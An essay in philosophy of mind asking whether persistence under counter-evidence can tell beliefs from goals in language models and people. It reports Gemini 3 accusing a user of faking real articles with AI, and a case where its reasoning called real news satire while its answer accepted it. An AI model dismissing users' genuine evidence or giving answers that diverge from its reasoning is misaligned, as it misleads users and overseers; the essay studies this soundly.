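# Why persistence under counter-evidence cannot separate goals from beliefs in language models

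## Beliefs, goals and the test that tells them apart by persistence

A persistence test is meant to tell beliefs from goals. The tester presents evidence against a claim and checks whether the state behind it changes. If it changes, the tester classes it as a belief, and if it persists, as a goal. The test relies on a familiar idea in the philosophy of mind, that beliefs should follow the facts while a desire can persist however many facts go against it. Language models fit this distinction badly because they sometimes abandon correct answers when nobody has offered a reason, and sometimes stick to false ones despite good evidence.

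The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy encountered this kind of persistence in November 2025, when he had early access to Google's model Gemini 3 and it would not accept that the year was 2025. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he kept giving the model articles and images from dates it took to be in the future. The model replied that they were all fake and that he was using generative AI to trick it. It cited features of real Wikipedia entries as evidence that they were machine-made, and it pointed to suspicious details in the thumbnails of a Google image search. Karpathy later noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded. He thought he might have had an early version with a stale system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation).

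Until the search, the model kept making a false claim despite what looks like good evidence against it. It may have believed the claim, or it may have been pursuing a goal. It is hard to see what wanting the year to be 2024 would mean, but a related goal, such as not falling for a trick, could produce the same replies. It is also possible that the model had neither a belief nor a goal here and was only repeating a pattern from text written before 2025.

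Here, a belief is a state that represents how things are and should change in response to evidence. A goal is a state that disposes a system to bring something about, which philosophers usually call a desire. Neither word implies consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that most theories of belief and desire don't require conscious experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

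Mere repetition comes from an entrenched disposition, a fixed tendency to produce a certain output without representing a fact or serving an end. The standard human example is a stutter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses against the simplest theory of desire. On that theory, desiring something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, so a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. The usual revision is that someone who desires p is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring p about. A person who wants a mango will go to the fridge, or to the shop if the fridge is empty, or ask a friend. Her behaviour changes with her beliefs about where mangoes are, while a stutter doesn't depend on beliefs in this way.

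### Direction of fit

The idea that beliefs and desires respond differently to the facts is called "direction of fit". Its best-known illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If tea is on the shopper's list and he buys coffee, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". If the detective writes "tea" when the man bought coffee, the mistake is in the detective's record. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), explains that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket.

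Beliefs are like the detective's record and desires are like the shopping list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* restates this in terms of truth and satisfaction: a belief is true or false depending on how the world is, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on whether the world comes to be as desired. The two lists can be identical word for word, so nobody could tell them apart by reading them. The difference shows only when the list doesn't match the basket, so it is natural to try to identify an unknown state by creating a mismatch between it and the world and seeing which one changes.

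That reasoning has a gap, though. Anscombe wrote about where the *mistake* lies, which is a claim about what ought to change. A detective's record is still a record even if he is too lazy to correct it. An experiment based on direction of fit also needs a claim about what beliefs and desires actually do.

Michael Smith, a philosopher who defends the broadly Humean view that action springs from belief and desire together, supplied such a claim in 1994. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote it in full. Smith's proposal is that the two states differ in how their existence depends on a perception with the content that not p, meaning an experience that represents p as false, whether or not the person trusts it:

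- a belief that p "tends to go out of existence" when such a perception occurs;
- a desire that p tends to endure, and disposes its subject to bring it about that p.

Smith offered this "very roughly, and simplifying somewhat", as only part of the difference, and the word "tends" allows for exceptions. The half about beliefs fits a view that Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, describes as widely held: a state must in fact respond to evidence, in some sense, to be a belief at all. The approach as a whole is more contested. Sobel and Copp argue that people's own beliefs and desires include exceptions to both halves of Smith's rule, and Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, returns to a reading based on norms.

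The desire half of Smith's formulation requires a state both to endure and to lead to action, but a persistence test checks only whether it endures. Suppose you tell someone that her front door is unlocked. If she wants it locked, her wish survives the news and she goes to lock it. If she is convinced that it is already locked and thinks you are mistaken, her conviction also survives the news, but she stays in her chair. Both states pass the persistence test, but only the wish leads her to act, so only the wish is a desire on Smith's full formulation.

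The test ignores the disposition to act, which most philosophers would consider more important to desire than persistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action-based theory, on which a desire is a disposition to act, as the most widely held account of desire, and counts Smith among its clearest exponents. The main rival theories it covers define desire by pleasure, by judgements or appearances of goodness, by attention, or by a role in reward-based learning. None of them makes persistence under contrary evidence the defining feature. A tester who classes a state as a goal because it persisted is therefore relying on a symptom that desires may well have, but that hardly anyone uses to define desire.

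### The test as a procedure

Written out for some claim p, the test has four steps.

1. **Elicit the state.** Ask the system whether p, or set it a task whose outcome depends on p, and record the response.
2. **Introduce counter-evidence.** Supply information that makes p less probable. A bare statement that p is false, with no reason attached, is disagreement and does not count.
3. **Elicit again.** Repeat the question or the task.
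4. **Classify.** If the response has moved away from p, class the state as a belief. If it has stayed put, class it as a goal.

Some versions record a probability in place of a yes or no, and look at how far it moves.

Karpathy's conversation can serve as a rough trial of the test, with "it is not yet 2025" as p. The model still asserted p after seeing the articles and images, which would make p a goal, but gave it up after the web search, which would make it a belief. The simpler explanation is that the search results were better evidence, and nothing suggests that a goal turned into a belief when he switched the tool on. A user can fabricate an article or an image much more easily than the output of a search tool, so a cautious believer might reasonably have rejected the uploads and accepted the search results. Karpathy also doesn't report the model trying to bring anything about, unless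 arguing counts. It is harder to rule out that the model was acting on an entrenched disposition. Its replies addressed each new exhibit in detail, which doesn't look like rote repetition, but a trained habit of debunking whatever a user uploads would look much the same.

### What a language model is, and why its answers are indirect evidence

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model produces text. The model takes in a prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", it gives some probability to "mat" and some to "aardvark". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the lists over many layers, so that the list for "sat" comes to carry information about the cat. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens,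 adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

The model's weights and its context determine the probabilities. The weights are the model's permanent settings, which training fixes. The context is the text the model is currently processing: the system prompt, the conversation so far, any search results, and whatever the model has already written. Processing the context produces temporary patterns of internal activity called activations. Goldstein and Levinstein look for any states that represent the world in the model's activations rather than in the text it writes.

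Developers train language models in two phases. In pre-training, they give the model the beginnings of existing texts and adjust its weights so that it predicts the continuations better. This makes the model good at continuing text but not very useful as an assistant. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by training it on worked examples and adjusting its weights towards the kind of response that people or other AI systems rate highly. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that neither phase directly pressures the model to represent the truth, because the two phases favour plausible continuations and responses that people like. They also argue, with decent evidence, that models represent the world anyway. Even so, a model may change its answer in a persistence test because agreement tends to earn good ratings, without changing how it represents the matter.

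The division between weights and context also makes it harder to say when a belief "goes out of existence". In an ordinary chat, counter-evidence enters the context but doesn't change the weights. If Karpathy had opened a new conversation with the search tool off, he would probably have had the same argument again. Whether the belief disappeared depends on whether it belonged to the trained model or to that one conversation.

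A model's answer can also fail to match its internal state within a single reply. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War. The reasoning text that the model produced beforehand, which users can read, treated the news results behind that answer as satire or an alternate reality. For other questions about current events, the reasoning described the search results as simulated, or 2026 as a fictional setting to play along with. A tester who scored only the answers would record that the model had accepted the evidence. The reasoning text suggests that it had not, but that text is also output, and is no more a direct reading of the model's state than the answer is.

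One response is to infer a belief from many answers instead of one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output reflects only noisily. They asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 responses to a case depend on one number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that the log-odds of a "yes" rise linearly with the log-odds of that number. They estimated the number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

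The predictions ranked held-out responses from highly capable models correctly at rates of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, but were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, but set aside whether the description is literally true. They also found that the inferred beliefs shift as a model reasons, so the beliefs in a running conversation can differ from those of the underlying model. I think these results moderately support talk of belief in language models but count against quick tests of it, because estimating one number took many varied questions, while a persistence test in its basic form compares two answers.

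### Why the verdict matters

Suppose a model keeps asserting a falsehood and its developers retrain it until it stops. If the assertion came from a belief, they have corrected an error. If it came from a goal, they may have thwarted that goal, which on some views of wellbeing makes the model worse off.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain how desires bear on wellbeing. On desire-satisfaction theories, which they call perhaps the most popular account of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. Hedonists, who measure wellbeing by pleasure and pain, can also connect it to desire, because many philosophers analyse a pleasant experience as one that its subject wants to be having. Objective-list theories, which count goods such as knowledge and achievement, depend less on desire. The difference between goals and entrenched dispositions also matters on Chris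 Heathwood's view, which holds that genuine attraction to a thing contributes to wellbeing but a bare disposition to pursue it does not. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that rote habit would count as a bare disposition, since it does not come from reasoning towards an aim.

None of this shows that any current system can be harmed. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a system may need consciousness as well as desire to be harmed. They add that whether AI systems have goals matters for a more practical reason, since much of the worry about powerful AI assumes that such systems will have goals that conflict with ours.

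Some systems store their goals as readable text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concentrate on language agents, which are language models inside a larger program that stores observations, plans and aims as sentences in a file. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party written in its opening description, and it went round inviting the other residents. A plain chatbot has no such file. For chatbots, Goldstein and Levinstein looked for dispositions to act that were stable enough to count as pursuing goals, and judged the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

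## Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires in people

If persistence separated beliefs from desires, it should do so in people, where we can usually tell which is which. Sobel and Copp looked for counterexamples to Smith's rule that beliefs tend to give way to a contrary perception while desires tend to endure. They call the belief or desire the "background state" and the contrary perception the "introduced state".

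Fred is sure that it won't rain. He sees huge black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain, but he stays just as confident. Nicole is sure that God exists. She admits that the problem of evil (why would a good and all-powerful God allow suffering?) makes it look as though there is no God, but she stays sure too. If Smith's rule defines belief, Fred and Nicole don't believe these things and only wish they were true. That is hard to accept, because Fred will presumably leave his umbrella at home, whereas someone who only wished for a dry day would take it.

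A defender of the rule might dismiss Fred's case as a malfunction, since Fred is probably being unreasonable. Jim's case is harder to dismiss, because he is reasonable to be sure that 2 + 2 = 4, even though no observation could change his mind. If he put two coins beside two others and counted five, he would correctly conclude that he had miscounted.

Sue, by contrast, has a fickle desire. She says she roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but her loyalties change often and seem to follow recent results. When the 49ers start losing, her desire for them to do well fades. By Smith's rule, she never really rooted for them and only believed that they would win. One could answer that Sue really wants to be on the winning side, and that this desire is stable. Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy it only by actually wanting some particular team to win, and that this second desire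 is genuine even though it does not last.

Smith also suggested identifying awkward desires by looking at betting. Someone who desires p should be willing to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as the prize. Sobel and Copp point out that this test fails for Sue too, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a prize-giver who awarded them the win would not give her that.

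Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, also cites the economist Amartya Sen's report that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier by outside measures. Sen's explanation was that the women knew health care was less available to them. Law takes this to show that they stopped wanting good care once they saw that they would not get it. But a health rating doesn't measure desire, and the women may have still wanted better care while judging their health by a lower standard. Still, most people can think of something they stopped wanting once it was clearly out of reach.

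### What counts as presenting evidence

Smith could revise his account to handle counterexamples like these, but Sobel and Copp give a more damaging argument for why such revisions fail. A fact doesn't change a person's beliefs if they are unaware of it. A man in a windowless room still believes that it is dry outside after the rain has started, because he has no evidence of the rain. Smith therefore needs some mental state that makes the person aware of the contrary fact, and he has to describe it without using the notion of belief, since belief is what he is trying to explain.

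This is why he uses the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not p". The simpler "perceiving that not p" would bring belief back in, because nobody would say a woman perceives that the road is wet unless she believed it was. But she can have a perception with the *content* that the road is wet and take it for an illusion.

A perception that contradicts a belief may not dislodge it. On a hot day, drivers often see what look like puddles on the road, but Sobel and Copp say an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Whether a perception dislodges a belief depends on whether the subject trusts the perception, which means believing that it is accurate. This creates a dilemma for Smith. If the state that is supposed to dislodge the belief is only an appearance, the subject can dismiss it and keep the belief. If the subject accepts it, it is already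 a belief, and Smith's account is circular.

Sobel and Copp consider two ways to avoid the circularity. One is to require a perception that counts as evidence that not p. The subject would have to regard it as evidence, or it would have no more effect than the puddles. But regarding something as evidence against p is itself a belief, so the account is circular again.

The other option is to say only that the introduced state has the content that not p, without specifying what kind of state it is. This doesn't reliably pick out beliefs. It would if minds contained only beliefs and desires, because a belief that p gives way to a belief that not p, while a desire that p survives that belief and can also survive a conflicting desire, since people often want incompatible things. Anything driven out would therefore be a belief. But people also have intentions, and a new desire not to visit Paris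 can drive out an intention to visit it. Even a desire can be driven out, because someone who becomes settled and content with never having seen Paris may stop wanting to see it.

Anyone who runs a persistence test faces the same difficulty when introducing counter-evidence. If the tester decides what counts as counter-evidence, a state may persist because the subject has dismissed that evidence, as Gemini 3 did when it called Karpathy's genuine articles fakes. If only evidence the subject accepts counts, the tester has to establish what the subject believes about the evidence before using the test to find out what the subject believes about p.

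Circularity is a bigger problem for Smith than for a tester, who has to recognise beliefs but not define them. A tester could check separately whether the subject accepts the evidence, for example by seeing whether she relies on it when planning something else. But the same method could usually be used to check directly whether she believes p, which would make the persistence test unnecessary.

### Beliefs that only tend to give way

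Smith wrote that a belief "tends" to go out of existence, and the obvious defence is that Fred and Nicole are exceptions to a tendency. Law considers two meanings of "tends". If it means that most beliefs give way, then some don't, and something else must make those states beliefs, so the rule would describe beliefs in general without defining belief.

The better reading is that every belief has a disposition to give way to counter-evidence, but other conditions can block it. Sugar is soluble even though a spoonful won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with sugar. Similarly, Fred's belief might be disposed to disappear when he sees storm clouds, while something in him prevents it.

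Law thinks that some beliefs lack even a disposition to give way. He imagines drawing two parallel lines of equal length on a board, checking them with a metre-stick, and then adding the marks at the ends that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but he still believes they are equal and sees no reason to suppose that this belief is even disposed to give way.

A defender of Smith could reply that Law's memory of measuring the lines blocks the disposition. If he forgot having measured them, he would probably go by how they look. This seems right, but the defender then has to say what an unblocked case would be. The natural answer is a case where the subject accepts the perception because he has no reason to distrust it, which leads back to the dilemma. The dispositional reading also makes a persistence result much less informative, because when a state persists, the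 tester has to find out whether something blocked the disposition before drawing any conclusion.

### Norms in place of tendencies

Another defence describes what beliefs *ought* to do instead of predicting what they do. Fred ought to lose confidence when he sees the clouds, and on this view that is part of what makes his state a belief, so his stubbornness is no objection. Gregory argues for an account of this kind, which distinguishes beliefs from desires by their normative relations. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) replies to Sobel and Copp and recommends the normative reading to followers of Hume, but warns that Kantians, their traditional opponents over what moves people to act, could accept it too.

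Zangwill's *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* works out the consequences of the view that attitudes such as belief and desire have essential normative properties. Sobel and Copp respond to a version of this view that he published in 1998. On that version, a state is a belief that p only if a perceptual experience that p would make the state rational, and a desire that p only if the state would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring p about.

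Their reply depends on what the norms are supposed to connect. The norm that people should believe p only if p is true, but may properly want p when it is false, assumes that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied. That is the very contrast that a theory of direction of fit is meant to explain. Zangwill instead connects beliefs to other mental states, which brings back the introduced-state problem. His "perceptual experience" has to bear on beliefs exactly as a belief would, without being one. Law, for example, *ought* to go on believing that his lines are equal, however they look. The norm therefore has to exempt perceptions that the subject has good reason to doubt, and Law observes that it then amounts to the familiar advice to proportion belief to evidence.

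Sobel and Copp also object that normative accounts get the order of explanation backwards. A murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. Similarly, they argue, beliefs ought to track the world because of something that beliefs are or do, and that would be the more basic difference between beliefs and desires. This view is plausible, but they don't prove it. Someone who thinks that attitudes are entirely normative will deny that anything more basic is needed.

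Even if the normative reading is right, it is of little help to a tester, who can observe whether a state changes but not whether it should. Fred's unchanged confidence could be a defective belief or a healthy wish, and the lack of change doesn't show which. Law also argues that a single state can be subject to both kinds of norm. If someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, you have evidence-based reasons to drop the belief and financial reasons to keep it. Law concludes that nothing prevents one state from having both directions of fit.

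### Assumptions and fantasies

Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, suspects that the usual account conflates a state's direction of fit with its revision conditions, the circumstances in which its holder should change it. Assumptions and fantasies show that a state can share belief's direction of fit without sharing its revision conditions. When you assume that p, you represent things as being a certain way, just as you do when you believe it. But the falsity of p needn't be a reason to stop assuming it, and students often assume false things in order to refute them. Archer's explanation is that revision conditions depend on an attitude's aim, and that belief, unlike assuming and fantasising, aims at truth.

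Archer therefore defines direction of fit by the inferences a state can take part in. "The office door is shut", together with "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", entails that Professor Smith is away. The command "Shut the office door!" does not, although it concerns the same state of affairs. Archer holds that beliefs work like the statement and desires like the command. He distinguishes the bare proposition, which a belief and a desire may share, from the "psychological content", which combines the proposition with the attitude towards it. Only a belief-like state has psychological content that can be true or false.

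By this standard, fantasies belong with beliefs. Someone pretending to be Harry Potter at a convention can reason from "I am Harry Potter" and "If I am Harry Potter, then Voldemort killed my parents" to "Voldemort killed my parents." The inference is valid even though he doesn't believe that he is Harry Potter or that Voldemort killed his parents.

If you showed this man his own passport, he would presumably go on acting as Harry Potter until the convention closed. A tester would record that the state had persisted and class it as a goal. On Archer's analysis it isn't a goal, and its persistence shows only that it doesn't aim at truth. Persistence may therefore help to distinguish beliefs from assumptions and fantasies, which inference can't do, but it doesn't distinguish assumptions or fantasies from desires. Archer's analysis relies on the idea that beliefs can be true and desires can't,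 which still needs the explanation Sobel and Copp asked for. But it gives an observer something to look for besides persistence.

### Hope, and evidence about value

Hope also makes persistence an unreliable test, because it is a desire-like state that evidence can destroy. *A State of Besire* (2021) argues that hope has both directions of fit and so is a "besire", a word attributed to J. E. J. Altham for a state that is both belief-like and desire-like. A novelist who has sold 20 copies may hope to win the Nobel prize. His hope is groundless in a way that merely wanting the prize would not be, and he will be unable to go on hoping once the committee announces another winner.

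Hope persists under strong counter-evidence, as desires do, but vanishes under conclusive counter-evidence, as beliefs do. For example, Brown believes he will get a raise until his boss tells him he won't. He then loses the belief, but he may still hope she will change her mind, and that hope can last until he sees his next pay cheque.

A Humean might say that hoping is just believing that something is possible and wanting it. *A State of Besire* answers with the example of Alex and Vera, who each receive a lottery ticket. Both think a win is possible but unlikely, and both would like to win. Alex daydreams about what he would buy, while Vera thinks the odds are too poor to get her hopes up. They share a belief and a desire, yet only Alex hopes. Perhaps Alex only gives the prospect more attention, in which case hope might still break down into simpler parts. Either way, the result of a persistence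 test depends on when the tester stops. Brown's hope counts as a goal if the test ends at the boss's refusal, and as a belief if it continues until the pay cheque.

Ordinary desires can respond to evidence too, if it bears on whether their objects are worth wanting. A woman who wants a particular job may go on wanting it after learning that the firm has hired someone else, but she may stop if she learns that the firm cheats its customers. In later work Gregory has defended the view that a desire is a belief about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing something. On this view, the news about cheating is evidence against the belief that constitutes her desire, while the news about the hire is not. This differs from the idea that desires are predictions which resist correction, because here a desire should give way to evidence against the belief.

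In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that if desires were beliefs, people would be systematically mistaken in treating the two as differently as they do. McCormack prefers a rival view, on which desire involves something like a perception of value, so that its object *appears* good. A smoker who is fully convinced that cigarettes are bad for her may still find the next one appealing, much as Law's lines still look unequal after he has measured them. McCormack attributes these appearances to an emotional capacity to detect value. This capacity depends partly on how the person already represents the situation, which is meant to explain why some desires respond to reasoning while others resist it. In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer raises two further objections, one to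 Gregory's version and one to the general idea that desires are beliefs.

Gregory and McCormack both accept that desires sometimes respond to evidence, though they disagree about how much and by what route. A tester who wants to rule out such a response has to use evidence that bears on whether p is true but not on whether p is desirable. Much ordinary news bears on both. If you hear that a restaurant has closed because of food poisoning, you will stop expecting to eat there tonight and probably stop wanting to.

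### Delusion

Delusions are the hardest cases for any link between belief and evidence. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, describes J.K., a woman with the Cotard delusion, who claimed to be dead. Her examiners asked whether she could feel her heart beat and feel hot or cold. She said she could, but that since she had these feelings even though she was dead, they could not be evidence that she was alive. A persistence test would count her conviction as a desire to be dead, but nothing in the exchange suggests that she had such a desire.

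Philosophers disagree about whether such patients believe what they say. Wilkinson (2014) treats this as a case of the general problem of distinguishing doing something badly from not doing it at all. On one view, J.K. believes but does it very badly, while on the other her thinking has gone so wrong that it no longer counts as believing. Flores lists several alternatives that opponents of the belief view have proposed, including imaginings, empty speech acts and hybrid states. One hybrid combines belief with desire, but none of the alternatives is a plain desire.

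Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, offers a principle for drawing the line. The common view that beliefs must in fact respond to evidence asks too much, Helton thinks, given how often people cling to what they already think. Helton requires only that people be *able* to revise their beliefs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who believes p and has strong, undefeated evidence against it is rationally obliged to revise the belief, unless some weightier obligation intervenes.
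2. Nobody can be under such an obligation without being able to carry it out, using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So anyone who believes p and has such evidence is able to revise the belief.

The person must have the ability now. Someone who can't read Mandarin isn't irrational for failing to change her mind after looking at a Mandarin text, even though she could take lessons. But a passing state of mind is no excuse. A juror whose dislike of the defendant keeps him from seeing the man's innocence still ought to see it, because he has the capacity to do so. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 also meets the requirement. No evidence against it is possible, so he never fails to respond to any, and Helton counts such states as trivially revisable.

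Helton tests the view on Sheryl, who believes on good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to change her mind about this one thing. She sees flyers and hears from friends that the market has moved to Sundays, and she even visits it on a Sunday by accident, but every Friday she turns up with her shopping bags. She sincerely asserts that the market is on Fridays, acts on the claim and reasons from it. Helton says that she doesn't believe it, and that her state is a supposition, an entertained thought or a pretence. Most people would say that she does believe it, and Helton accepts that the result is counterintuitive but argues that, on balance, we should welcome it. A critic could keep the ordinary verdict by rejecting the first premise and could argue that Sheryl believes that the market is on Fridays but is excused from revising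 her belief.

Whether delusions are beliefs then depends on whether patients can revise them, which Helton leaves open. Flores argues that they can, because people with delusions have a capacity to respond to evidence which other factors "mask". Similarly, a runner who can finish ten kilometres in under 40 minutes still has that capacity when she is too injured or exhausted to use it. In the Capgras delusion, a patient claims that an impostor has replaced his partner. He recognises her face but no longer feels the usual warmth when he sees it, and since lasting brain damage causes this, every meeting seems to confirm the delusion. Reasoning biases can also mask the capacity. So can motives, since admitting to a delusion means admitting that something is seriously wrong with one's mind, which few people would do readily.

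The case for a masked capacity to respond to evidence is stronger in some patients than in others. J.K. engaged with what her examiners told her, but a person can take account of evidence without being able to weigh it properly. L.U., who also thought she was dead, conceded that moving and talking were not typical of dead people. She then expressed some doubt, and within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. The timing suggests that the conversation may have caused her recovery, but a single case can't show that it did.

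Flores relies more heavily on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists help patients to examine the evidence for their delusions. Reviews have found that it works, but most of the effects are small to medium, and many patients don't improve. Therapists also work to build trust, so the evidence alone may not explain an improvement. Flores would say that trust removes a mask. That reply is reasonable as long as researchers can identify masks independently, since otherwise any state that never changes could be said to have a hidden capacity to change. Researchers can sometimes do this. For example, training that teaches patients to notice their own reasoning biases, without challenging the delusion itself, also reduces delusions.

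On Flores's view, a belief should persist while a mask is in place, so a tester would have to remove the likely masks, present the evidence again and see whether anything changes. To rule out belief on Helton's view, a tester would have to show that the subject *can't* revise the state with her present abilities, and a single refusal doesn't show that. Both views give only a necessary condition on belief, so a state that does give way may still not be a belief. Sheryl's conviction that the market is on Fridays would survive every variation a tester could devise. On Helton's view, that would show that the conviction isn't a belief, but it would be no reason to think that she wants the market to be on Fridays.

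## The view that goals are predictions that refuse to update

The best case for the persistence test comes from predictive processing, a group of neuroscience theories that treat resistance to correction as part of what a desire is. According to these theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses are about to send and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one. It can do this by revising the prediction, which theorists call perceptual inference, or by moving the body so that the senses deliver what it predicted, which they call active inference.

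In *Active inference and speech motor control*, Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026) illustrate belief and desire with a single word. A listener who expects to hear "head" but hears "had" can conclude that the speaker said "had". A speaker who predicts the sound of "head" but hears herself say "had" adjusts her mouth until the vowel comes out right. Both start with the same prediction and the same error. The listener's prediction works as a belief because she revises it to match the sound, while the speaker's works as a desire because it stays fixed and she changes the sound instead.

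### Andy Clark's version

The philosopher Andy Clark has developed this idea into an account of desire, starting with movement. In *Radical predictive processing*, a section of his 2015 essay *Embodied Prediction*, he calls motor control "subjunctive" because the brain predicts the sensations a person would have if she were already performing the action. When she wants to raise her arm, her brain predicts the sensations a rising arm would produce in her muscles and joints. Her arm is still at her side, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes remove the error by moving the arm.

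Clark uses Anscombe's shopping list to explain that perception and action differ in direction of fit, even though the brain computes them in the same way. He also does without a separate measure of what is worth doing. Engineers who model movement often include a cost function, a score that penalises, for example, jerky movements. On Clark's account, the brain instead expects to move smoothly, and he extends the same treatment to rewards and desired results at every level. He grants that this doesn't make the computation any easier.

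In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark describes desires as "webs of prior 'beliefs'" that shape the brain's predictions, some of which then bring about actions. He writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". A "belief" in this technical sense is a probability estimate in the nervous system, which the person may be unable to put into words. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a morning coffee. Her brain predicts a future in which she is drinking coffee, the lack of coffee produces an error, and she reduces the error by making coffee.

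According to Kiverstein and colleagues, the philosopher Colin Klein objects that the brain could just change its prediction. A starving man could remove the error by no longer predicting that he eats when he is hungry. Clark's answer relies on precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal or prediction is. Predictions that help to keep us alive are deeply ingrained, so the brain treats them as highly precise and acts on them instead of revising them. Precision also changes with circumstances, which is meant to explain why a possible action attracts someone at one time and not at another.

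### A worked example

A simple formula shows how one number can play both parts. Let x be the predicted value, o the observed value, and k the readiness to update, which lies between 0 and 1. The revised prediction x' is then

x' = x + k(o − x)

Suppose that the prediction x is 10 and the observation o is 4. If k is 1, the new prediction is 10 + 1 × (4 − 10) = 4, which matches the observation, so there is no gap for action to close. If k is 0.1, the new prediction is 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 9.4. That leaves a gap of 5.4, which action can close by raising the observed value.

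In the standard Bayesian treatment, the prediction and the observation are both bell-shaped estimates, and k is the observation's precision divided by the sum of the two precisions. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the observation, k is 0.1.

A robot that shakes hands might expect a certain firmness, with a single parameter setting how far it revises this expectation when it feels the other person's hand. At a high setting, the robot adapts completely and its handshake is limp, while at a low setting it hardly adapts and squeezes until the handshake is as firm as it expected. Someone who knew only how the robot behaved might say that it had a belief in the first case and a desire in the second.

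To include the squeezing, the example needs a second number, a, which is the fraction of the remaining gap that the robot closes by squeezing in each round. If a is 0.5, the first squeeze raises the observed firmness from 4 to 6.7. If the robot keeps updating and squeezing in turn, the prediction and the observation meet at about 8.9. The robot lowers its expectation a little, but most of the change is in the handshake's firmness.

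### Cutting the link to action

Disconnecting the robot's motors sets a to 0 and leaves k at 0.1. After the first observation, the prediction is 9.4, as it was when the motors worked. A tester who looks only at how far the prediction moved will get the same result in both cases, although the robot without working motors can't change the handshake and has only a stubborn belief about how firm it is.

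If the observed value stays at 4, even this belief falls to about 6.1 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 4. With a low k and no link to action, the robot learns slowly, and only a k of exactly 0 would stop it from learning. The result therefore depends on how long the tester waits, as it did with Brown's hope for a raise.

A goal needs some way to affect the thing it is about, even if something is currently blocking it. A paralysed man who cannot reach a glass of water still wants it, because his desire would guide his movements if he could move, and it already affects what he asks for and plans. The robot with its motors switched off is a borderline case, since it would squeeze again if someone reconnected them. A thermometer jammed at 20 degrees in a room at 16 is a clearer case. Its reading resists correction completely, but nobody would say that the thermometer wants the room to be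 warmer, because its reading cannot affect the temperature.

Clark's own theory allows for this disconnection. If predicting a movement causes it, it is hard to see how anyone could think about reaching for a cup without reaching for it. *The many faces of precision* (Clark, 2013) suggests that the brain reduces the weight on errors from the muscles and joints while it enters a state that roughly means "I reach for the cup". This produces a mental simulation of the reach while the arm stays still. The same high-level state can therefore produce either an action or a simulation, depending on whether its errors reach the muscles.

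### Whether one state can do both jobs

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press argue that explaining behaviour requires belief-like states that track what is probable and separate desire-like states that track what is valuable. Their main complaint is about precision, which is zero-sum in predictive models of the brain. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less weight to the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence.

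This causes trouble when a person reaches for a mug. Her hand is by her side and she wants it to be holding the mug, but one state cannot represent both. Defenders of the theory say that the brain gives less weight to incoming signals about the hand until the movement is complete. Yon and colleagues reply that people do monitor their movements as they make them. If something disturbs a reach, the person sees where her hand has gone and corrects its course, so she needs to know at the same time where her hand is and where she wants it to be. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate the two kinds of information, but deny that this could be true at every level.

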